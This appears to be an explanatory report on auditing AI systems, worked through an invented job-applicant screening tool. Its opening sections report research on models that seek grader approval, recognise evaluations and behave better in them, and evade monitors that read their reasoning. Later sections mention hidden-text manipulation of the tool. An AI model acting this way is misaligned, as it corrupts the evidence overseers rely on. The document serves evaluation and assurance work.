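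In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied how training might encourage reward-seeking. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A model that has learned to please graders may do well in a test for that reason alone.

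The problem continues in the newest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This could make test recognition harder to detect, because evaluators often look for it in the same reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has just taught them to do well on the developers' alignment benchmarks.

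A simple formula shows how far recognition can distort a result. If the model recognises a share *r* of the test cases, then

measured failure rate = *r* × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *r*) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model fails in 4% of real cases, but recognises three-quarters of the test cases as tests and never fails in those. Its measured failure rate will be about 1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise but no closer to 4%.

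If a model can recognise that it is being tested, this most affects red-team tests and scripted safety tests that find no failures, because their scenarios often look artificial and the model may have learned how a well-behaved model should respond. Any failure these tests do find still counts. Bias tests with obviously invented candidates are also at risk. Functional tests are less affected if they use real inputs that arrive by the usual route. Monitoring looks at real cases, so there is usually no test to recognise, and unit tests that replace the model with a stand-in are unaffected.

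With black-box access, the auditor can check whether the screening tool reacts to being tested. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 real applications, then submits them again with a line added to the prompt saying that this is a test. Ordinary variation should change about 15 marks. If 60 change, the model reacts to tests, and the auditor should give less weight to clean results from any test it could have recognised. If only 15 change, the result is mildly reassuring, although the model may respond to subtler clues or may already have recognised the first batch as a test.

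### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model for a short period before release. Since October 2026, two leading developers have let some of them work inside the company. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

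| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Varies. Apollo Research has six people there for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A separate scope for each assessor |
| Company's rights over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
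| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could use.

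The main argument for such access is that companies don't publish much of the relevant evidence. Anthropic argues that publishing all of it would help malicious actors and competitors, so outsiders should inspect it and share their reasoned conclusions. Embedded evaluators can also examine the company's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will look for whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, including while OpenAI staff use them internally. Evaluators who can observe models in actual use rely less on tests that the models might recognise.

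Access on these terms still has limits. METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic took 11 weeks and included about 15 staff interviews, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The limits appear tighter at OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence may therefore stay silent.

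OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

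Redaction is a bigger problem for readers outside the company. In a March review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) examined five redactions and judged that none hid much that would have helped the public understand the risk. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers, redacted information was important to the conclusions only where the report said so. This had changed by November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss. Nobody outside can check whether those conclusions follow from the evidence, so they are best treated as an informed expert's opinion.

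Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and that METR's social ties to the company would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. However, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), says that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

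METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't answer the objection about power. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank examiners work for a regulator, while METR is there at the company's invitation.

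### Evidence tables and an assurance prototype

Few auditors will have a desk at the company they examine, so they need a way to decide which records to request. Gomez and colleagues offer a table that pairs each piece of evidence with a check that could expose a problem. They wrote it for internal auditors at leading AI developers, who report to the company's board, but most of it also suits an outside auditor and a smaller system:

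| Evidence | Check from Gomez and colleagues | The same check on the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Board and risk committee minutes | Did any release go ahead despite unresolved safety concerns? | Did recruiters object before the launch, and what happened next? |
| Copies of the model | Is the released version the one that evaluators tested? | Do the hashes match, and do old applications still get the same marks? |
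| Full red-team reports | Did the repairs remove the cause or only block particular prompts? | Does a reworded version of the hidden-text trick still work? |
| Incident reports | Did each incident lead to a suitable response? | After the tool declined everyone for a weekend, did the company reconsider those applicants? |

For a company's safety policy, Gomez and colleagues suggest that an auditor find a documented case in which the policy stopped or changed a release. A policy that has never changed a decision may be working well, but the auditor has no evidence of that yet. Their table is a proposal, and they do not report a trial of it.

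The prototype by Kim and colleagues has had small trials. Assessors interview everyone from managers to users, collect data, code and documents, and rate each stage of a system's life on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They rate the organisation's process separately from its results. The system as a whole receives one of four final grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This ranking is useful because a company that withholds its records cannot receive a better grade than one that shares them and does badly.

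The researchers tried the method on two systems and found problems with both that a functional test would not have shown. One system labelled business documents at a private firm, which had already abandoned it, and the other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Interviews with four people at the firm showed that managers had pushed the project to show they were doing something with AI, and that nobody had properly consulted the intended users. At the agency, a user said there was no way to get concrete information about the tool's effect on people.

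However, the trials did not collect data on either system's performance, so although they showed that the interviews can find problems, the checks on results remain largely untested. The researchers also ran the trials themselves. Six outside experts were mostly positive about the method, but one could not imagine any past employer agreeing to third-party assurance. The centre that helped fund the work is sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm whose industry could profit from selling such assurance.

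### Reconstructing one past decision

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a cheaper check, in which a company must reconstruct one real decision from its records within a short time. It suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses. The file should contain:

- a timestamped record of the input, the output, the action taken and any human changes
- the "system in force" at the time, including the model version, instructions, settings and approvals of changes
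- the information that shaped the outcome and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks made, monitoring data from the period and the reasons for any later changes

In a hypothetical drill, the auditor picks an application that the screening tool declined in March. The company finds the file, the text with the name removed and the model's reply within a day. But the log doesn't record which prompt was in use, and the company changed the prompt twice that month. The functional test may therefore not apply to this applicant, and nobody can work out how many decisions came from the prompt version that passed.

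If the company can't reconstruct a decision in a drill, that is evidence of poor records, but not that the decision was wrong. A successful drill proves little about other cases, especially if the company chose the case itself. Even if the auditor picks ten decisions at random and the company reconstructs all ten, up to 26% of its decisions could still be impossible to reconstruct, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the auditor picks thirty and the company reconstructs them all, that limit falls to just under 10%.

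## How much confidence a second kind of test adds

Even a carefully checked test can pass when the claim is false. An auditor may therefore want a second test of the same claim, and has to judge how much confidence it adds.

### Bayes' rule with two tests

In this invented example, the logistics company has repaired the screening tool and claims that it turns away at most 5% of the applicants who could do the job well. The auditor starts with even odds that this is true. The functional test compares the tool's marks with recruiters' judgements. In a second test, an interview trial, depot managers interview a random sample of applicants without knowing how the tool marked them. The auditor estimates how often each test would pass:

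| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | 95% | 20% |
| Interview trial | 90% | 30% |

Bayes' rule says how a pass should change the odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the claim is true / chance of a pass if it is false)

Odds of 4.75 to 1 mean a confidence of 4.75 / 5.75, or 83%. The results are:

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Confidence |
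|---|---|---|
| Functional test passes | 1 × 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 | 83% |
| Both pass, with independent errors | 4.75 × 0.90 / 0.30 = 14.25 | 93% |
| Both pass, with a shared mistake | 4.75 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 5.34 | 84% |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the interview trial cuts the remaining doubt from 17% to 7%. A larger functional test could not do this. Suppose the functional test has a 20% false-pass rate, with 2 percentage points due to chance and 18 due to recruiters who misjudge certain kinds of applicant. Enlarging the test could remove at most the 2 points, which would raise confidence from 83% to 84%. The interview trial is the weaker test on its own, but it adds much more because managers who meet the applicants can catch mistakes that the recruiters make on paper.

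The last row of the table covers the case where recruiters and managers make the same mistakes, for example because both work from a job description that wrongly demands unbroken experience. The tool rejects good applicants who took time off to raise children, and both groups agree with it. If a false claim that has passed the functional test also passes the trial 80% of the time, the trial adds only about one percentage point of confidence.

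### Mistakes that AI tests share

Several kinds of mistake can fool more than one test of an AI system:

| Shared mistake | Example for the screening tool | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong requirement | Recruiters and managers both follow the flawed job description | Ask experienced warehouse staff what the job needs |
| The same data | The functional and bias tests both use last spring's applications, which include few scans | Draw one sample from another season |
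| The same model as judge | One language model grades the tool's written reasons and also decides whether red-team attacks succeeded | Have people grade a sample from both tests |
| The same artificial setting | The model recognises both tests and behaves better in them | Compare the results with decisions in real use |

Tests that share a wrong requirement are a particular danger when nobody has a reliable set of correct answers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often evaluate AI against an existing human or automated process that nobody has certified. If that process is biased, several tests that rely on it can give the same wrong result.

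The auditor can estimate the overlap by planting faults. The company could make 100 altered copies of the tool, each designed to turn away some group of good applicants, and compare their marks with the judgements recruiters and managers have already given. Suppose the functional test misses 20 of them. If the two tests err independently and the interview trial misses 30% of all the copies, it should miss about 6 of those 20. If it misses 16, the auditor should use 80% instead of 30% in the calculation. As in mutation testing, the planted faults have to resemble real ones.

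Improving a shared oracle can add more confidence than adding another test that relies on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with made-up probabilities. Correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. If testing starts only when the specification is clear enough to yield a good oracle, the figures become 99.5% and 13%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the software is correct by about 7.5 instead of 3.

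### When good news lowers confidence

Safety engineers call separate lines of evidence for one claim the "legs" of an argument. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much a second leg adds in a simplified example. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For the testing leg, engineers run the system thousands of times, and the oracle, which judges whether each response is correct, reports no failures. For the verification leg, they use formal proof to check that the software matches its specification.

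The testing leg relies on an oracle and the verification leg on a specification, and either may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which a wrong oracle never reports a failure and a wrong specification lets any software pass verification. They also expect the two mistakes to occur together, since someone who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the oracle.

In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and both together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but the combined doubt would be 1.4% if the two doubts were independent. In another example, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance that both are wrong is 10%, rather than the 4% it would be if their errors were independent. Testing alone leaves 7.4% doubt, and adding verification reduces it only to 6.2%.

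The overlap between specification errors and oracle errors can matter more than anything else in the calculation. One version assumes flawless verification and a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. With the same test results, the doubt remaining after both legs succeed is 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

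A second leg that supports the claim on its own can even lower confidence when added to the first. Suppose the mistake shared by the screening tool's two tests is so strong that the interview trial passes 95% of the time when the claim is false and the functional test has passed. If the claim is true, the trial passes only 90% of the time, because even a good tool sometimes fails by chance. A pass on the trial then lowers the odds from 4.75 to 4.75 × 0.90 / 0.95, or 4.5, and confidence from 83% to 82%. The same trial can pass only 30% of the time across all cases in which the claim is false, so a pass on its own would raise confidence from 50% to 75%.

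Littlewood and Wright found a more dramatic case:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Verification succeeds | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each leg supports the claim, but someone who already has the test results becomes less confident in it after learning that verification succeeded. The imagined expert thinks software is very rarely perfect, and so expects less than 1% of systems to pass verification if the specification is correct, but all of them to pass if it is wrong. Success therefore makes a wrong specification look much more likely. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which would make the 10,006 clean tests worthless as evidence. The probability that both are wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.

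Too many clean tests can also reduce confidence, even without a second leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because an oracle that misses failures becomes a more plausible explanation than a nearly perfect system. An auditor should be just as suspicious if the screening tool agrees with the recruiters on all 1,500 applications. Recruiters often disagree with one another, so perfect agreement may mean that the recruiters saw the tool's marks before judging.

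Littlewood and Wright do not say whether real experts hold beliefs that produce these reversals, and they acknowledge that some of their numbers look unrealistic. They also searched for cases where adding a supportive testing leg lowered the confidence given by a supportive verification leg, and found none. The reversals are therefore a warning about shared mistakes, but auditors should not expect reversals to be common. The smaller loss, where a second test adds much less than independence would suggest, does not require unusual beliefs.

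### Starting from beliefs that an assessor can defend

An auditor's final confidence also depends on how confident they were before any test. If the tests' errors are independent, the functional test and the interview trial together raise an auditor's confidence in the claim from 50% to 93%. An auditor who starts at 10% reaches only 61%, and one who starts at 90% reaches 99%. A company and a regulator who start with different levels of confidence could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the claim.

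Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the room for such choices. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable starting point that fits those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an early formal version. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a common form of the problem, which is to find how likely the next *m* runs are to succeed after *k* runs without a failure.

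The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives each range *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. The true rate could be anywhere within its range, so the method chooses the rate *x*ᵢ in each range that makes this fraction as small as possible:

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)^(*k* + *m*) / Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)^*k*

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the screening tool will log exactly one mark for each of the next 100 applications. The tool has done so for 300 in a row. The worst-case probability depends heavily on what the auditor could defend beforehand:

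| Beliefs the auditor can defend | Worst case before the test | Worst case after 300 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1% | 33% | 36% |
| The same, and 50% sure that it is at most 0.1% | 60% | 84% |

With only the first belief, the least favourable starting point puts the failure rate at 1% or slightly higher. At exactly 1%, the tool has a 37% chance of getting through 100 applications without a failure, so even an endless run of clean tests could not raise the worst-case chance above 37%. Adding the second belief gives the test results something to support. That belief might come from thorough unit tests of the logging code, in which case the unit tests supply a starting belief and the functional tests supply the results that update it.

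Testing can be futile without enough earlier evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a conservative assessor with weak evidence can become more doubtful about the failure rate as successful tests accumulate. The paper recommends gathering enough other evidence before starting this kind of testing.

Salako and Muhammad explain that a "conservative" answer for one claim may not be conservative for another, because the least favourable starting point changes with the claim. Their formula assumes independent runs, and they cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to dependent tests and cites its use in assessing the safety of autonomous vehicles.

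*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method for language models. The method begins with a set of starting beliefs and reports the range of answers they produce. It weights each type of task by how often users need it, and uses results on one type to inform the estimate for related types. Good results on Python code, for example, provide some evidence about performance on C++ code but almost none about performance on legal questions. The method assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. That suits the screening tool if it reads each application separately, but the researchers say that AI agents working through long tasks need a different approach.

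### Average, worst result, veto or judgement

An auditor usually has tests of several properties, and some regulators or customers will want one overall result. Suppose the company scores five tests from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 80 for each:

| Test | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Unit tests | 95 |
| Functional test | 90 |
| Bias test | 40 |
| Red-team test | 85 |
| Monitoring | 90 |

The average is exactly 80, so the tool would pass even though the bias test found a serious problem. The company could also raise the average to almost 84, without helping any applicant, by reporting the functional test as four separate tests that each score 90.

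Other rules avoid this problem but have their own weaknesses:

| Rule | Result for the tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80, a pass | Good scores hide a bad one |
| Worst result | 40, a fail | One noisy test can decide the outcome, and all tests need a comparable scale |
| Veto on any failed test | A fail | With many tests, a sound tool will often fail one by chance |
| Reasoned judgement without a number | The auditor explains why the bias result matters and what the company must do | Different auditors may reach different conclusions |

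NIST's ARIA pilot used a version of the worst-result rule. Greenberg and colleagues caution that choosing how to combine results can require deep knowledge of the subject.

A veto is the best choice when a failed test disproves something that the main claim requires. For example, if the claim requires that the tool not decline strong female applicants much more often than strong male ones, passing unit tests can't make up for failing that requirement. But a sound tool with a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests will fail at least one of them 64% of the time, so it would usually be rejected if every test carried a veto. The company and the auditor should agree beforehand which tests carry a veto and when a failed test may be repeated on new data.

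Averaging results is appropriate when they measure the same property on the same scale. For example, an auditor can average the error rates for scanned and other applications, weighted by their share in real use. Otherwise, a written judgement is usually better because readers can see which result the auditor considered decisive and argue with the reasons.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

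Some researchers want to go further and calculate a single confidence figure for the whole argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. They could not reproduce any worked example for two of the other three, and the third had none that suited their approach. The study also appeared as a journal article (Graydon and Holloway, 2017).

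In one example, a system has 21 hazards. Replacing the good evidence for one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence lowered the calculated support for safety only from 0.801 to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. Counting 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard then lowered the support to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. In another method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

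Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work in practice. One paper had an experiment with 31 students, and another had a survey of 21 safety experts. Few of the papers explained how much confidence would be enough to put a system into use. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown these uses of probability theory to be a sound basis for such decisions, not that the theory itself is wrong. They suggested checking whether different people get similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with high figures have fewer accidents.

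Bloomfield and Rushby reply that auditors should calculate confidence only after they have challenged the argument and found it logically sound. The unfavourable evidence about one hazard would then stop the assessment before anyone calculated a figure. They also argue that no single formula suits every argument. If an auditor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three supporting claims, the result depends on how those claims relate to one another:

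| Relationship between the supporting claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 85% |
| Each is independent evidence against the same doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

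This reply deals with the particular counterexamples only by leaving the most important decision to human judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, and they do not report the tests that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The calculation can also still mislead. In one of their examples, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from an automated analysis of the code combine to give 99.5%. They then multiply by a 90% confidence that the two are suitably independent, which gives 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because the calculation assigns no weight to the evidence if the two are not suitably independent.

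The problem is harder for the most advanced AI systems, where mistakes could do serious harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that an AI model would not make cyberattacks unacceptably more dangerous. This part has seven components, all of them necessary, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The researchers doubt that anyone could reach such confidence in judgements about future events, and they expect it to be harder still for a complete argument.

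Another part of their argument concerned taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack, revise its safety argument and then take the system offline. Confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which gives 22% when multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose earlier method the researchers had used, agree that multiplication is right here because each step depends on the one before. Even an imprecise low figure like this is useful, because it shows that the developer should start by improving detection.

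Barrett and colleagues also suggest estimating the probabilities with language models instead of a panel of experts, which would make the process easier to repeat. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. The researchers also recommend that people from outside the company challenge the argument. They suggest that high confidence in a claim might be more achievable with several different lines of evidence. That again depends on how much the errors in those lines overlap.

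People can still make better decisions by using numbers to compare assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to its failure. They also recall that before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. For the screening tool, the auditor can report that confidence is 93% if the two tests err independently and 84% if they share the suspected mistake. If the regulator requires 90%, the auditor must next find out whether the recruiters and managers used the same flawed job description.

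## Building an assurance case from the five kinds of evidence

After this testing, the logistics company has a folder of reports on its screening tool. A regulator who reads them will find results but no explanation of why those results justify using the tool. An assurance case provides that explanation in steps that someone else can check.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often build a case with a method called claims-arguments-evidence, in which the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

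For example, the company claims that the screening tool removes applicants' names before the language model reads anything. Its evidence is a report in which all 40 unit tests of the name remover pass. Its argument is that the tests cover every rule for removing names and that every application goes through the tested code. Because the company has written this argument down, a reader can ask whether applications that arrive by email also go through that code, which might not have occurred to anyone if the company had only attached the report to the claim.

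Assurance cases sometimes omit the argument linking evidence to claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The author splits the top claim into sub-claims until a test can address each one. The split can follow the possible harms, the parts of the system or the stages of its life. Feakins and colleagues first divide a claim about catastrophic harm into two dangers, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. They then divide each danger into controls during development, at release and afterwards. The author must also argue that the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim. If the logistics company forgot about manipulation, its case could fail even if every sub-claim it did include were true.

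### Goal structuring notation

The main way to draw such a case is goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, industry had previously relied almost entirely on narrative text. A GSN diagram starts with the top claim and branches down to the evidence:

| Element | Shape | Role | Example |
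|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The tool removes names before the model reads the text |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author splits a goal | Argue separately about each way the tool could fail |
| Solution | Circle | A pointer to evidence | Unit test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting in which the claim applies | One employer, 20,000 applications a year |
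| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Something the author takes as true | The supplier has not changed the model |
| Undeveloped goal | Diamond below the goal | A claim that still lacks support | A goal awaiting more data |

A solution only points to data or results. "Functional test report" is a solution, but "the functional test proves that the tool is accurate" is a claim that needs support.

Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

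### Types of claim and evidence for AI

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, most of them about AI, and sorted the contents into types. They distinguish three types of claim:

| Type of claim | Meaning | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | The system is safe, or at least as safe as something else | The tool makes no more errors than a single recruiter |
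| Constraint-based | The system is safe within stated limits | The tool is fit for use at this one employer |
| Capability-based | The system is safe because it cannot do certain things | The tool cannot send messages to applicants |

Arguments can also take several forms. Developers can argue that the safeguards together are enough (a demonstrative argument), that the system does no worse than a baseline (comparative), or that they have found and removed the cause of an earlier failure (causal). Other arguments compare an estimated risk with a limit (risk-based) or rely on compliance with a recognised standard (normative).

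The researchers sort evidence into seven families: empirical tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, data from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings. Functional tests and red-team tests both belong to the first family but fail in very different ways, so an auditor can't tell from the family names alone how well two pieces of evidence complement each other.

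The review found that many cases claim a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing how good the baseline is. At most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring after release.

Lee and colleagues then apply their method to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaces one of the two officials who score suppliers' bids. Bids have no officially correct scores, so the researchers claim that an official working with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two officials. In a test on 200 synthetic bids, pairs of officials were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and official-AI pairs 2.8%, both below the 5% limit. The researchers conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

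The case is a useful illustration of the format, but its evidence shows only that the two kinds of pair were inconsistent about equally often in one small test. The difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than one bid in 200. The researchers say the 5% limit applies to the difference between the two processes, but then compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. If each bid counts once, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1.3% to 6.1%, past the limit. The researchers report measuring fairness but give no figure for it. Consistency also doesn't show that the scores are good, because two reviewers can agree on a bad one.

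### The case for the screening tool

The logistics company's first assurance case fails. The company wanted to claim that the tool declines at most 5% of strong applicants (those the recruiters would interview), but in the functional test it declined 10%.

In the rest of this invented example, the company rewrites the prompt to give applicants the benefit of the doubt and fixes the two weaknesses that the red team found. It then freezes this version and repeats its unit, functional and red-team tests. The new functional test uses 2,500 fresh applications, 500 of them from strong applicants. The tool declines 15 of these 500 strong applicants (3.0%, interval 1.8% to 4.9%). It also lets through more weak applicants than before, so its overall error rate is still 3%.

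In outline, the GSN diagram for the new version looks like this:

- Goal 1: The screening tool is fit for first-round screening at this employer until the model or its use changes.
  - Context: 20,000 applications a year, with nobody routinely reading those the tool declines.
  - Assumption: The supplier has not changed the model since the tests.
  - Strategy: Argue separately about each way the tool could fail.
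    - Goal 2: The code removes the applicant's name before the model reads the text. Solution: unit test report.
    - Goal 3: The tool declines at most 5% of strong applicants. Solution: functional test report.
    - Goal 4: The tool declines strong women at most three percentage points more often than strong men. Solution: bias test report.
    - Goal 5: The two known ways of manipulating the tool no longer work. Solution: red-team report.
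    - Goal 6: The company will notice if the tool gets worse. Solution: monitoring plan and log.

The next step is to look for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as the 10% result in the first functional test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a suspicion that the recruiters misjudge applicants. Barrett and colleagues treat a case as incomplete until its authors have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

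| Sub-claim | Why the evidence supports it | Strongest defeater | Another kind of test that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code removes names | The rule is exact, and the tests catch about three-quarters of inserted faults | Emailed applications may bypass the name remover | Functional test: send an application by every route and read the text that reaches the model |
| At most 5% of strong applicants are declined | The sample is random, and the whole interval is below 5% | The recruiters may share the tool's mistakes | Interview trial: depot managers meet a random sample of applicants |
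| The gap between women and men is at most three points | The test compares the error rates directly | The interval extends past three points | Monitoring: add the strong applicants from each monthly sample |
| Known manipulation fails | Both attacks failed in 300 trials, and four new testers found no others | Someone may post a new trick online | Monitoring: search incoming applications for hidden text and instructions to the model |
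| The company will notice if the tool gets worse | Recruiters check 500 random decisions a month, which would reveal a doubling of errors within a month 85% of the time | The log may omit files that the tool couldn't open | Unit test: give the logging code an unreadable file and check that it records it |

Some of these answers are stronger than others. Sending an application by every route is quick and nearly conclusive, at least until the company adds another route. The interview trial helps only if the managers don't repeat the recruiters' mistakes, so the company should first correct any errors in the job description that both groups use.

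The program can only find the kinds of manipulative text it searches for, so the possibility of a new trick remains a doubt in the assurance case. The company can reasonably accept this doubt, because a weak applicant who cheats still has to pass an interview.

The table also shows that the branches depend on one another. Monitoring supports the last sub-claim directly and addresses the defeaters of two others, so a fault in the log would weaken three of the five branches. An auditor with little time should start with the log. Passing the name-removal branch adds little support to the branch on women and men, because details such as captaining a women's football team remain in the model's input.

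### The unsettled bias branch

In the new functional test, the tool declined 10 of 250 strong female applicants (4.0%) and 5 of 250 strong male applicants (2.0%). The gap of two percentage points is within the limit of three, but its confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the company has not shown whether the tool meets the limit.

If the company raises the limit to five points after seeing the result, the auditor should reject the new limit unless the company can justify it on grounds other than that result.

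Collecting more data is better but may take a long time. If the gap were one point, the company would need about 560 strong applicants of each sex to bring the upper end of the interval down to three points. It has already tested 250 of each, and the monthly samples add about 50 of each, so this would take a little over six months. If the gap stayed at two points, the company would need about 2,230 of each, which would take more than three years. The supplier would probably replace the model before then, and the old data would no longer describe the tool.

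The paired test gives another reason for caution. Among pairs of applications that differed only in the football team, the men's captain did better in 22 and the women's captain in 8. That result came from the version before the repairs, so the company should repeat the test.

In the meantime, the company has to narrow its top claim. It can't simply delete Goal 4, because a tool that treats women much worse than men is not fit for screening. But it can give the tool less power. The narrower claim could be:

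The screening tool is fit to decide the order in which recruiters read applications, provided that they read every application before inviting anyone.

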